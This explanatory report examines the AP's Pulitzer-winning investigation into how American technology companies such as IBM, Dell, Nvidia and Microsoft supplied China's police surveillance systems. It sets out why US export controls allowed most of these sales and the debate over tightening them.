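# Dake Kang's AP surveillance reporting and US export controls on AI and surveillance technology

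## What did Kang and the AP find about American technology in Chinese policing?

In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, published an investigation into how American technology companies helped build the surveillance systems of China's police. Dake Kang, the AP's chief investigative correspondent for Greater China, wrote the main article, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, from Beijing. Kang (2025) reported that over a quarter of a century American firms "to a large degree designed and built" those systems, and that they sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies. IBM and the other companies that responded said they had complied with US export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to certain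 buyers. If they did, objections to the trade concern the rules as well as the companies.

Two Chinese systems recur in the findings. Beijing began planning the Golden Shield, a programme to digitise the national police, soon after it sent troops against the Tiananmen protesters in 1989. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a later system for Xinjiang, the far-western region where the authorities detained around a million people, mostly from the Uyghur minority, in camps and prisons. The IJOP is an example of predictive policing, in which software combines personal data, such as calls, payments and travel, to flag people as likely to offend or protest.

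Kang worked with Garance Burke in San Francisco, Byron Tau in Washington, Aniruddha Ghosal in Hanoi and the independent reporter Yael Grauer, and the five won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting (Pulitzer Prizes, 2026). The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021) had already described a 52-gigabyte police database from Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, which Grauer had obtained and which ran on software from the Chinese company Landasoft. The AP project began with Grauer, who acquired a trove of emails and documents in 2021, pitched it to another outlet and then took it to the AP, according to Study Hall's *From Layoff To Pulitzer* (2026). Kang joined in late 2022. He told Li Yuan, host of the Chinese-language podcast Bumingbai, that a story about a Chinese company serving the Chinese state would have had some value, but that readers abroad needed a subject that concerned them (*Dake Kang*,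 2026). Kang found that connection in Landasoft's annual reports, which disclosed a past relationship with IBM.

### The evidence

The AP drew on several kinds of sources, and each supports a different kind of claim. In *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*, Kang (2025) described how the reporters obtained and checked their material.

AP reporters obtained more than 20,000 internal Landasoft emails and a large company database through an intermediary who would not be named. They looked up the phone numbers in this material and compared its contents with public records. The emails are good evidence of what Landasoft's staff did, whom they sold to and where their software came from, but much weaker evidence of what anyone at IBM's headquarters knew.

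A whistleblower carried thousands of pages of classified blueprints and accounting ledgers out of China from Huadi, a state-owned military contractor and IBM partner. Three outside specialists judged the classified papers authentic, and one of them, Conor Healy of the surveillance research publication IPVM, called it "effectively inconceivable" that they were not. Blueprints show what engineers meant to build and who helped with the design, but purchase ledgers are better evidence of whether the equipment arrived.

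ChinaFile, a magazine of the non-profit Asia Society, gave the AP over 4,000 procurement bids, and AP reporters found others. Zoe Haver's separate study, *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, used the same kind of record. A bid can link a specific product to a specific police buyer. But police often buy through a Chinese dealer, so a Dell server in a police tender doesn't prove that Dell made the sale or knew where the server went.

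The marketing material is stronger evidence of what the companies knew. The reporters collected hundreds of presentations, flyers and posts on the Chinese social network WeChat, in which companies advertised directly to police, sometimes using Communist Party terms such as "stability maintenance" and "key persons" (people on a police watch list). A company that advertised a product for controlling key persons cannot easily claim it was unaware of that use. But advertisements don't prove that the products were delivered. The AP relied on interviews with more than 100 people for its account of what police did with the technology, and most of them spoke anonymously because they feared for themselves and their families.

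### From i2 to the Xinjiang platform

The best-documented case begins in 2011, when IBM acquired i2, a program for analysing police intelligence. The AP established from corporate records that IBM licensed Shanghai-based Landasoft to sell i2 to Chinese police. The reporters concluded from the leaked emails that IBM's agents in China sold i2 through the 2010s to police units, the Ministry of State Security (China's secret police) and the police in Xinjiang.

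IBM disputes the last of these. It said it had no record of any sale of i2 to the Public Security Bureau in Xinjiang, that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, and that it has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. The two accounts could both be true, since a manufacturer may have no record of a reseller's sales.

Landasoft then made its own product. Nureli Abliz, an engineer for the Xinjiang government who now lives in Germany, saw it at a closed exposition in April 2015. The company promoted it there as a way to detain extremists before they caused trouble. One of Landasoft's project managers wrote in an email that the platform was "developed based on i2". Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police that autumn, about a year after IBM's involvement ended, according to IBM's dates.

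When the mass detentions began in late 2016, Landasoft's software compiled dossiers from a central police database and attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators questioned the people it picked out, computed risk scores and decided whom to detain. But Abliz said that superiors told officers "computers cannot lie", and that many obeyed the software out of fear. Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people whom the system had wrongly rated high-risk.

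Kang reported that the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017. The figure predates the AP's investigation and comes from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), a confidential notice that became public in 2019 in the China Cables leak. It covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 people to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. They placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508. (In the English translation, the prefecture totals add up to 200 more than the headline figure.) The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reported that China's government called the leaked papers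 "pure fabrication and fake news".

The notice mentions neither Landasoft nor IBM. The link between the 24,412 people and American software rests on the AP's own evidence that Landasoft's program powered the platform. This evidence consists of the emails, a leaked copy of the software, and interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers. The AP's account went further than earlier ones. In 2021 The Intercept had described the IJOP as a government system mentioned in documents in the Landasoft database. More than 400,000 police reports, which officers and informants in Ürümqi filed through a Landasoft app between April 2017 and April 2019, offer some support for the AP's account. They show that Landasoft's tools were used in the city's policing at the height of the detentions. The Xinjiang Documentation Project has published a selection of them. However, these reports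 also came through Grauer, so they are not a fully independent check.

### Huadi and the Golden Shield

IBM's i2 product passed through a reseller and was then copied, but the Huadi papers describe more direct involvement by IBM. Huadi is a subsidiary of China's biggest missile contractor, and its blueprints show that it worked with IBM in 2009 on the second phase of the Golden Shield, including a counterterrorism system for the Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security. One blueprint lists "Consolidate Communist Party rule" as an aim and includes plans for databases to track hundreds of thousands of people online. The AP established from a leaked ledger that Chinese police spent tens of millions of dollars on products from companies such as IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft to upgrade the Golden Shield.

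IBM described any relationship it may have had with Chinese government agencies as "old, stale interactions". It said any abuse of the older systems today is "entirely outside of IBM's control" and was not something it contemplated at the time. It also said it suspended dealings with Huadi in 2019. In these statements, IBM did not deny that the design work took place. IBM also said of the national fingerprint database, which Huadi built with IBM's help, that it never sold the Chinese government any "fingerprinting-specific product or technology" in violation of US law. On the Golden Shield's updates, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it "knowingly sold technology" to the Chinese police or military. Huadi did not respond.

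### What the companies sold

Export law treats a chip, a hard drive and an online account differently, so this section groups the findings by product. Most of the detail is in the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* (2025).

The chipmakers Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add artificial intelligence to camera systems, including systems in Xinjiang and Tibet, until the US government imposed sanctions. These partnerships were with makers of police equipment rather than with the police themselves. Ties with other surveillance firms lasted longer. Nvidia posted on WeChat in 2022 that two of them, Watrix and GEOAI, used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk. In 2019 marketing material, Intel described a fingerprint reader it had improved with Hisign, a company that sold to the Xinjiang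 police, and reported a full test with a municipal police bureau. Nvidia told the AP that it does not work with Chinese police and that its relationships with Watrix and GEOAI had ended. It did not address its older post about a police institute that used its chips for surveillance research. Intel said it had had no technical engagement with Hisign since 2024 and would "act swiftly" on any "credible misuse".

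**Servers and storage.** Dell and its then-subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage devices to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, and to organizations that supplied those police with data, as late as 2022. This is the most significant finding from after 2019 because the sales were in the regions whose treatment had prompted the sanctions. In 2019 Dell had also advertised a "military-grade" police laptop with "all-race recognition", made with the Chinese firm Yitu. Dell said it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with export controls. The evidence on the hard-drive makers comes mostly from their own promotions. Seagate wrote on WeChat in 2022 that it sold drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that help police "control key persons". In 2024 Western Digital promoted its partnership with the surveillance company Uniview, months before Washington sanctioned Uniview over rights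 abuses. Both drive makers said they obey the law wherever they operate.

**Analytics and databases.** Besides i2, Xinjiang's police and data systems used database and server software from Oracle and Microsoft. Engineers told the AP that Chinese officials favoured domestic hardware but could not replace the foreign software, because it performed well and worked with systems that American companies had already built. In 2009 IBM, Oracle and the mapping company Esri sold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of software for a national police mapping system. Such systems alert officers when a blacklisted person leaves a province or even a village. Oracle did not comment on the record. Esri denied involvement but did not respond to specific examples.

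IBM kept promoting i2 after it broke with Landasoft. It held a conference for the product in Beijing in 2018. A presentation that appears from its metadata to date from the same year named the internet police of Shanghai and Guangzhou as users. In a later article, the Associated Press reported on internal IBM slides about a sale of i2 to China's economic crimes police. Landasoft sold its copy to the disciplinary commissions.

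**Cloud accounts.** In 2018, during the Xinjiang detentions, the surveillance contractor Landasoft registered accounts with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, hoping to offer cloud products to its police clients. There is little evidence of how much it used them. AWS said that Landasoft had used "very limited cloud services" for a short time, and not for the Xinjiang crackdown software. Microsoft said that Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, which Microsoft closed in 2021, and that any Landasoft data was gone.

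Until the AP contacted Thermo Fisher Scientific in August 2025, the company's website advertised DNA kits to Chinese police as "designed" for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and ...". The company ended sales in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, but it still promotes kits to police elsewhere in China. It said the kits work across diverse populations and "do not have the capability to distinguish among specific ethnic groups".

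The AP reported that outrage and sanctions over Xinjiang slowed the trade considerably starting in 2019, and that Chinese companies then began to build on American products or replace them. Much of the AP's evidence from later years is advertising, or maintenance of equipment that police already owned. Contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products remain common, often with third parties. Police use systems that run on this kind of equipment to watch Yang Guoliang, a farmer in Jiangsu province whose family has fought a land seizure since 2009. A maintenance contract from 2025 is firm evidence that police still depend on the product, but it does not show that the American maker earns anything from it or that anything has left the United States since the first sale.

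### Did the sales break the law?

Nobody the AP quoted said that the sales broke US export laws. Four practising lawyers told the agency that sales like these could go against at least the spirit, if not the letter, of the laws at the time, and the companies denied it. Raj Bhala, a trade law specialist at the University of Kansas, said the issues were in "the kind of gray area that we put in exams". Speaking generally and not about any particular company, he said they would raise concerns about possible violations: "But I really stress 'possible.' We need to know more facts."

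In Amanpour and Company's *How U.S. Tech Created China's Police State* (2025), a television interview three weeks after publication, Kang said the team had not found "hard evidence" of export-control violations. Kang said the companies were instead "walking right up to the line of what is permissible", working with Chinese surveillance firms as long as those firms were not under sanctions. Kang also said that China's policing apparatus would not have existed without American help, which is more than the documents can establish. They are evidence of who supplied the police, but not of who would have done so otherwise, and German, Japanese and Korean firms were also selling in that market.

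Kang told Bumingbai that Washington allowed the trade because Americans twenty years ago saw China as the world's largest undeveloped market, the government wanted to help companies enter it, and big companies had the power to talk officials out of restrictions. On television, he blamed lobbying for keeping bills from a vote and said the Commerce Department had tried several times to close loopholes but had run out of time and met opposition.

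Kang has not offered a programme of reform. When the television interviewer suggested there was a bipartisan consensus that such conduct needed regulating, Kang answered "Absolutely" and turned to the record of failed attempts. In *UChicago alumni earn Pulitzer Prizes* (2026), Kang told UChicago News that he hoped the Pulitzer would draw attention to the reporting and the people in it. Kang did not endorse a particular bill or rule in any of these interviews.

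## Why did US export rules allow most of these sales?

American companies can sell many products to China without asking the government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern civilian goods and dual-use items, those with both civilian uses and military, police or intelligence uses. A seller needs a licence only if the product, the buyer or the intended use triggers a control. For most of the years the AP investigated, selling a server or a database to a Chinese police bureau triggered no control. The rules on police equipment listed batons and fingerprint systems but not ordinary computers. BIS did not restrict any Xinjiang police by name until 2019, and its rule on military buyers did not cover Chinese police until 2020.

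### Which products need a licence?

The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a Commerce Control List of the products it controls, with the reason for controlling each one. One reason is crime control, and Congress restricted sales of crime-control items to China after the 1989 Tiananmen killings. In the January 2026 text of the regulations, this category includes fingerprint equipment, computers built for fingerprint work, police-model infrared viewers, and various weapons and restraints. It does not include security cameras, surveillance hard drives or facial recognition systems.

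Officials updated the category, but mostly for older kinds of equipment. In September 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, created separate entries for saps (small weighted clubs), police helmets and shields, and fingerprint inks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Commerce Control List To Update and Clarify Crime Control* (2010) covered striking weapons, restraints, shotguns and electric shock devices. The year before, IBM had worked with Huadi on the second phase of the Golden Shield. Burke, Kang and Tau reported in the AP article *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat* (October 2025) that US regulators warned sex shops not to ship novelty gold handcuffs to China but broadly permitted sales of routers, servers and software to Chinese police.

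Even the fingerprint controls apply only to products made for fingerprint work, so a general-purpose server can fall outside them even if police later load a fingerprint database onto it. This probably explains why, as Burke and colleagues found, American companies could still sell equipment to process, store and compare fingerprints.

In October 2020 BIS began to consider human rights when it reviewed licence applications for products it controls for other reasons. This gave it more grounds for refusing a licence, but did not extend the licence requirement to any more sales.

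Advanced AI chips are the main exception to this light treatment of computing hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting them in October 2022 and gave China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts" as the reason (BIS, 2023). The controls depend on a chip's performance, so they apply to Chinese universities as well as police bureaus. They don't cover older and slower chips, which can also run camera systems. In August 2025 President Trump announced a deal to lift the controls on some Nvidia and AMD chips in exchange for 15% of the revenue.

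### Buyers on the Entity List

Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on the Entity List, and BIS usually refuses it. The requirement generally covers every product under US jurisdiction, including ordinary office computers. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which organisations to list. They can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the procedures, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

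In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang. They were the region's public security bureau, 19 bodies under it and eight companies, including Hikvision and Dahua, China's two largest surveillance firms. In 2020 BIS added more surveillance companies and the national police ministry's forensic science institute, which it took off the list in 2023.

Listing individual entities can cover only some of the buyers in a country with police bureaus in every province, city and county. By July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed 103 entities for human rights reasons (BIS, 2024). Listed companies could also buy through subsidiaries that were not on the list. BIS published an "Affiliates Rule" in September 2025 to stop this and then paused it, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*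 (2026).

### Police as "military end users"

Other controls apply to certain kinds of buyer, even those the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never listed. The most important one for Chinese police is the military end-user rule. BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* (2024) defines military end users to include "national police" and government intelligence organisations as well as the armed forces.

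For China, the rule once restricted only military uses, such as maintaining weapons. On 29 June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to military users, so sellers of certain products to the national police need a licence even when the purpose is civilian. BIS's original guidance generally excluded provincial and municipal departments from the term "national police", according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *BIS Issues New FAQs Regarding the Expansion of the Military End Use*. In the December 2021 update of its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), BIS read the term much more broadly, writing that in China national police authority can extend from the ministry "down to all subordinate agencies/bureaus".

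The AP's best-documented cases, including the i2 sales and the Golden Shield contracts, came before these changes. Dell and VMware sold to police in Xinjiang and Tibet as late as 2022, so some of those sales may have come after the changes. Whether a particular sale needed a licence depends on the exact product, the buyer and what the seller knew.

The rule applies only to listed products. The August 2026 version, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, includes some electronic components, cameras and encryption products. It also includes computers that perform more than 0.5 "weighted teraflops", or half a trillion calculations a second after an adjustment for the type of processor. Many modern servers exceed that threshold. A program that finds connections between people is listed only if its encryption features qualify it. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence,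 but an applicant can overcome the presumption by showing that the use is exclusively civilian.

A stricter rule covers every product under US jurisdiction, but only for military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025) names only one Chinese body, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. The Ministry of State Security is a civilian agency, so it falls under the military end-user rule, which covers fewer products.

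### Resellers and cloud accounts

The military end-user rule applies when the seller has "knowledge" that a restricted user will receive the product. BIS counts awareness that this is highly probable as knowledge, and it infers that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids the facts, for example by declining to ask who its customer is.

Sales through a distributor are harder to control. Under guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a distributor does not become a military end user by selling ordinary laptops and phones to both military and civilian customers. The manufacturer needs a licence if it knows that the distributor intends to pass the products on for a military use. A manufacturer might therefore expect some of its servers to reach police without knowing which ones, and it has little legal reason to trace them.

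The i2 case was different because IBM licensed Landasoft specifically to sell to Chinese police, so the type of customer was known. The rules at the time did not require a licence to sell that kind of software to police.

Renting computing power through a cloud service has not counted as exporting a chip. Export controls apply mainly to goods, software and technology that someone sends abroad or hands over, and a Chinese customer who logs in to a data centre uses its chips without receiving them. Burke and colleagues found procurement bids in which SDIC Contech, a Chinese state-owned technology company, sought access to data analysis services on AWS and Azure. The government-backed Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute sought $280,000 worth of OpenAI services through Azure. The bids do not show that either organisation received the services. OpenAI said it does not support access to its services from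 China.

Companies on the Entity List can also use American cloud services. Hikvision and Dahua used AWS to offer networked surveillance to customers abroad, according to marketing material on their websites. Hikvision also advertised a video platform that customers could run on Azure. Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision or working with it to serve others. AWS did not respond on the record to questions about this gap in the rules.

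BIS has some power over services. Since 2021 it has required Americans to obtain a licence before supporting the military intelligence agencies of China and certain other countries. In December 2022 Congress extended this power to help for foreign "security" services, a term that includes police. BIS proposed using the extended power in 2024 but has not done so. A rule of November 2026 narrowed the cloud gap for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies.

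### Four products and four routes

The table below shows the usual result of applying these rules to four products, though a real case would also depend on the product's technical classification. It uses the crime-control text of January 2026, the military end-user rule as last revised in December 2024, and that rule's product list of August 2026.

| Product | Listed Xinjiang police bureau | Unlisted police bureau elsewhere | Unlisted bureau, through a reseller | Cloud account for police |
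|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Licence needed, usually refused | Licence needed if the server is fast enough or has listed encryption features | Same as a direct sale if the seller knows that police will receive it; otherwise no licence | Generally no licence |
| Link-analysis software, such as i2 | Licence needed, usually refused | No licence unless encryption features bring it under the rule | Same as a direct sale if the seller knows that police will receive it; otherwise no licence | Generally no licence if the program stays on the provider's computers |
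| Advanced AI chip | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed, whoever the final buyer is | Generally no licence before November 2026 |
| Police fingerprint reader | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed, whoever the final buyer is | The reader needs a licence, but an online matching service generally does not |

The controls in the table are weakest for link-analysis software, although the AP tied that kind of product most directly to the detentions in Xinjiang. Before October 2019 the Xinjiang bureau was not on the Entity List either, so the table's first column would have looked much like the second. Until mid-2020 a company could sell an ordinary server to the unlisted bureau without a licence.

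### How the Commerce Department promoted the trade

For more than a decade, the Commerce Department, which enforced the controls, also helped American companies find security customers in China. Burke and colleagues traced this work through archived pages of the US Commercial Service, the department's export promotion arm. In 2004 the service invited American companies to show security technology at a Chinese exposition, and in 2006 it advertised opportunities in China's "safety and security" market. Its Gold Key programme, which arranges meetings with potential buyers, connected sellers with Chinese security agencies and officials.

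In 2007 the department hosted a webinar on selling surveillance tools to China's public sector. For $35, participants could learn about "market entry-strategies and long-term market penetration plans". Jeanette Chu, who worked at the US embassy in Beijing and helped give the webinar, told the AP that she had concerns at times and constantly wondered what the "scary potential" of each product was.

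Under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama, the service promoted trade shows on policing, including some that displayed "biological identification technologies". In 2010 it advertised a chance to sell China's central government a city-wide system of "security, surveillance, and alarm systems". That year, Ambassador Jon Huntsman led a business mission to Xinjiang, where the authorities had arrested thousands of Uyghurs after deadly unrest in 2009.

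The archived pages do not show which sales resulted from this work, but they indicate that Washington's permissiveness was partly deliberate, since officials who saw the Chinese police market as a danger would hardly have advertised it. The department stopped mentioning work with Chinese police in its annual reports for industry only after the Xinjiang sanctions.

### Failed attempts to close the gaps

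Members of Congress introduced bills in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013 to extend the post-Tiananmen restrictions to newer policing technology, and none passed. Chris Smith, a Republican congressman from New Jersey, introduced the first, the Global Online Freedom Act. It had bipartisan support, but technology companies and their trade associations lobbied against it.

In 2008 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling "biometric devices" and "integrated security systems", but it ran out of time before the next administration took office. It tried again to tighten controls on surveillance products in 2014 and 2015, but most of those changes were not adopted.

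Kevin Wolf, then the assistant secretary in charge of export controls, began drafting a rule on surveillance equipment in early 2016. Wolf told Burke and colleagues that it was hard to define what to restrict because mass surveillance can rely on ordinary cameras and software that almost always have harmless uses. His own colleagues told him the draft was too complicated, and it went no further.

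Between September 2024 and September 2025, members of Congress tried four times to stop Chinese companies from using cloud services to rent chips they could not buy. All four proposals failed, after more than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and trade associations had worked on them.

### The July 2024 proposals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to closing the gaps in the rules on sales to police in July 2024, when it proposed a separate category of "foreign-security end users". The category would have covered bodies with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", from the national ministry down to city bureaus. It would also have covered others that perform these functions, and BIS gave prisons, labour camps, re-education facilities, forensic laboratories and data centres as examples. A private contractor that monitored people for the police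 could have been included. Fire, ambulance and civilian rescue services would have been exempt.

The rule would have applied to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and to those that Washington embargoes on its own or considers sponsors of terrorism. Sellers would have needed a licence for any product on the Commerce Control List that they knew was for a security end user. That list is much longer than the one in the military end-user rule. Products not on the Commerce Control List would have needed no licence unless BIS had specifically told the seller to get one, so some link-analysis software might again have been exported without a licence.

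The proposal was more lenient than the existing rule in one respect. BIS now presumes that it will refuse a licence to sell to national police. Under the proposal, it would have judged each application separately and presumed refusal only if the sale posed an unacceptable risk to human rights. The restriction on services would also have been narrower, covering only the security bodies that BIS had marked on the Entity List.

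BIS also proposed adding facial recognition to the crime-control items. The new entries would have covered systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, and software designed to match faces. They would have left out products that unlock a phone, car or building, and software that only detects a person or an object. BIS expected the proposal to lead to fewer than 200 licence applications. The proposal received 17 public comments.

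A companion proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), would have moved national police from the military category to the new one. It would also have expanded controls on sales to military buyers and civilian intelligence agencies, including China's Ministry of State Security, from the short product list to every item under US jurisdiction.

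The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not put the security end-user rule into force. Burke and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the effort had stalled after business opposition. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's undated regulatory summary, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists a withdrawn proposal to change which items fall under crime control, but the description is too brief to identify it as the 2024 proposal. In September 2026, BIS's overview of end-user controls still had no category for foreign security agencies.

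## Who called for tighter controls, and what are the arguments?

Within three weeks of the AP's first articles, rights groups, politicians from both parties, and people Chinese police had watched were calling for action. Only some asked for new export rules. Others wanted companies to testify or to voluntarily stop selling to Chinese police.

### Demands in Congress

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the Associated Press that he hoped to summon the companies before Congress to explain how customers used their exports. He complained that technology firms had cooperated poorly with similar inquiries and said, "I think eventually we're going to have to subpoena these people."

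John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, called on companies to help Congress write laws restricting exports of technologies that enable oppression, and to work harder to stop smugglers from taking their products into China. Most of what the AP described did not involve smuggling, because the products could be shipped to China legally. Action on smuggling would therefore help enforce existing bans but leave most sales to police unaffected.

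Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees export controls, called for "robust export controls" to keep American technology from enabling human rights abuses. She did not say which products or buyers the controls should cover.

Chris Smith and Ron Wyden spoke mainly about why earlier efforts had failed. Smith, who introduced the first of the failed bills in 2006, told Burke and colleagues that the United States had been "naive or complicit in the extreme" and that "money talks" in Congress. Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said the companies had "a big wallet" in common, and that this caused the slow progress as much as anything.

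Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed more specific remedies in the committee Democrats' November 2025 report, *The CCP’s Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights*. According to Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China’s surveillance system*, he recommended controls on how Chinese firms use cloud services and limits on the computing power used to train facial recognition and predictive policing software. He also wanted to stop subsidiaries and distributors in other countries from obtaining controlled parts.

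### Rights groups and people under surveillance

The International Campaign for Tibet asked companies to "sever immediately any remaining ties" with China's police state, and asked Congress to hold companies that work with Chinese security firms accountable. Zumretay Arkin, vice president of the World Uyghur Congress, went further and said American companies should stop providing surveillance technology to the Chinese government, a much larger customer than the police. Companies could take either step without a change in the law.

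Yang Caiying, whose family in Jiangsu the AP had followed, wanted a law banning only sales to the police. From exile in Japan, she began collecting signatures, online and in the street, for petitions urging the US government to bar American firms from making such sales. Her mother and sister each received a prison sentence of more than a year in September 2025.

Two other witnesses had appealed to Congress before the AP published its reporting. In 2023, Gulbahar Haitiwaji, a Uyghur who spent more than two years in Xinjiang's camps, urged it to stop American companies from being complicit in the surveillance of Uyghurs. In 2024, Zhou Fengsuo, a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989, asked it to investigate the companies' role. In October 2025, Haitiwaji told Burke and colleagues that little had changed, and Zhou called the government's record "a strategic failure".

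*China's Technogenocide*, an April 2026 report from Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs by Cota, Elkins and colleagues, contains the longest list of proposals. They wrote it to advise the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs on what to lobby for. They recommended making mass surveillance an explicit legal ground for export controls, as weapons of mass destruction already are. They also wanted Washington to restore its bans on advanced AI chips and to treat remote use of a controlled chip like an export.

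Some of their proposals concern know-how, which can reach China without a sale. Duke University researchers published a dataset in 2016 for tracking people across several cameras, and Cota and colleagues describe it as a crucial training source for software that tracks Uyghurs. A rule restricting sales to police would not have stopped that transfer. Cota and colleagues' proposals include reviewing sensitive patents before companies enter joint ventures with Chinese partners, and putting barriers around sensitive research at universities with joint institutes in China.

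### What Congress did next

Smith and Moolenaar cited the AP's findings in a letter of 29 October 2025 to Solicitor General D. John Sauer, who represents the government before the Supreme Court (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2025). They asked him to support letting a lawsuit against the network equipment maker Cisco proceed. They called litigation "one necessary tool" for making companies comply with American policy, but did not ask for a new export rule.

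No hearing or subpoena is known to cite the AP's work, and it is unclear whether any bill does. Smith also co-chairs the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a joint body of members of Congress and administration officials that monitors human rights. The commission's *Chairs Release 2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists six bills as the chairs' priorities, on matters such as forced labour in the seafood industry, organ harvesting and Hong Kong's judges. None of the six centres on exports of police technology.

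Later oversight dealt mostly with China's access to advanced AI, which is a different problem from a police bureau buying a database. The select committee scheduled a hearing for April 2026 on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge. In July 2026, Warren pressed BIS over gaps in its chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

### Harmless uses and police buyers

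Most of the technology police use for surveillance also has innocent uses, which made the 2016 rule difficult for Kevin Wolf to draft. Wolf, who now advises companies on compliance, told Burke and colleagues that 99 percent of the uses are harmless and that a ban on cameras capable of facial recognition would "blow up international trade". Eric Hirschhorn, who ran the export control office under Obama and had earlier represented a trade group for technology exporters, asked whether the US should stop selling computers to China because one in 10,000 might store data about a dissident.

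Neither number looks like a measurement, but the objection is a good one against banning a whole class of products. It is much weaker against a rule that restricts particular buyers, because Hirschhorn's odds describe computers sold to the whole of China. The share of servers that hold data about dissidents would be far higher among those sold to a police intelligence unit, and a hospital could still buy the same model. Police forces also run payrolls and traffic lights, so a buyer rule would block some harmless sales unless officials judged each one separately, as BIS proposed to do in 2024.

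Companies similarly argued against Smith's 2006 bill that the computers, servers and routers they sold in China were the same as those they sold elsewhere. This argument supports regulating the buyer instead of the machine, but it is less convincing for products that companies advertised specifically to police, such as the Seagate drives "tailor made" for police video systems.

Manufacturers can check buyers more easily in direct sales, where the police bureau's name is on the contract. Many police tenders are also public, and journalists have collected thousands of them, so a compliance department could search them too. Sales through dealers take more work. The manufacturer would have to make the dealer name the final customer, compare that name with public records, and keep checking after delivery, because equipment can change hands. Cota and colleagues propose a similar system, in which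 manufacturers would report on their distributors and known resellers and would still have duties after the sale, as arms makers do.

The government could not list every buyer for sellers. Cota and colleagues point out that China registered 32.73 million new businesses in 2023, and that the Entity List tends to include large firms like Hikvision but miss small contractors and software suppliers. A rule covering anyone who does police work would not need a list, but sellers would have to decide who fits the description. Landasoft would have been easy to classify, but an electronics wholesaler with a few police customers among thousands of others would be much harder, so the objection still has some force in cases like that.

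### The cost to ordinary trade

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposals. In a filing that Burke and colleagues quote, the Chamber predicted that the proposals would "slow business considerably" and that companies would probably lose customers who posed no security or human rights concern.

BIS had expected fewer than 200 licence applications from its main proposal on police buyers, but the Chamber was concerned with costs that this estimate leaves out. A company might have to check thousands of customers to find the few who need a licence, and some customers would rather switch to a supplier that asks fewer questions. However, the Chamber represents the businesses that would pay these costs, and the quoted passage gives no figure for the losses.

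The cost also depends on which demand Washington adopts. Yang's proposed ban on sales to police would affect far fewer customers than Arkin's proposal to stop supplying the Chinese government, because the government also runs schools and hospitals.

### Would Chinese companies fill the gap?

Nvidia told Burke and colleagues that continuing to ban American computing from "commercial markets" helps only foreign competitors and undercuts efforts to create American jobs. It also said that it does not make surveillance systems and did not design its H20 chip for police surveillance. Other technology companies argue that restrictions push China to develop its own supply, which strengthens its position in AI.

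China can certainly replace some of what it buys. In the podcast interview *Yaqiu Wang on Surveillance, Censorship, and Emerging Technologies in the PRC* (Feinberg, Wang and Patja, 2026), the human rights advocate Yaqiu Wang said that Chinese companies had invented much of the government's AI technology with heavy state investment, while also using what was available from abroad. Wang did not say which products were Chinese and which were foreign, but the AP's engineers had said that officials could not replace foreign database and server software. The argument that China can replace foreign technology is therefore stronger against controls on hardware than against controls on that software.

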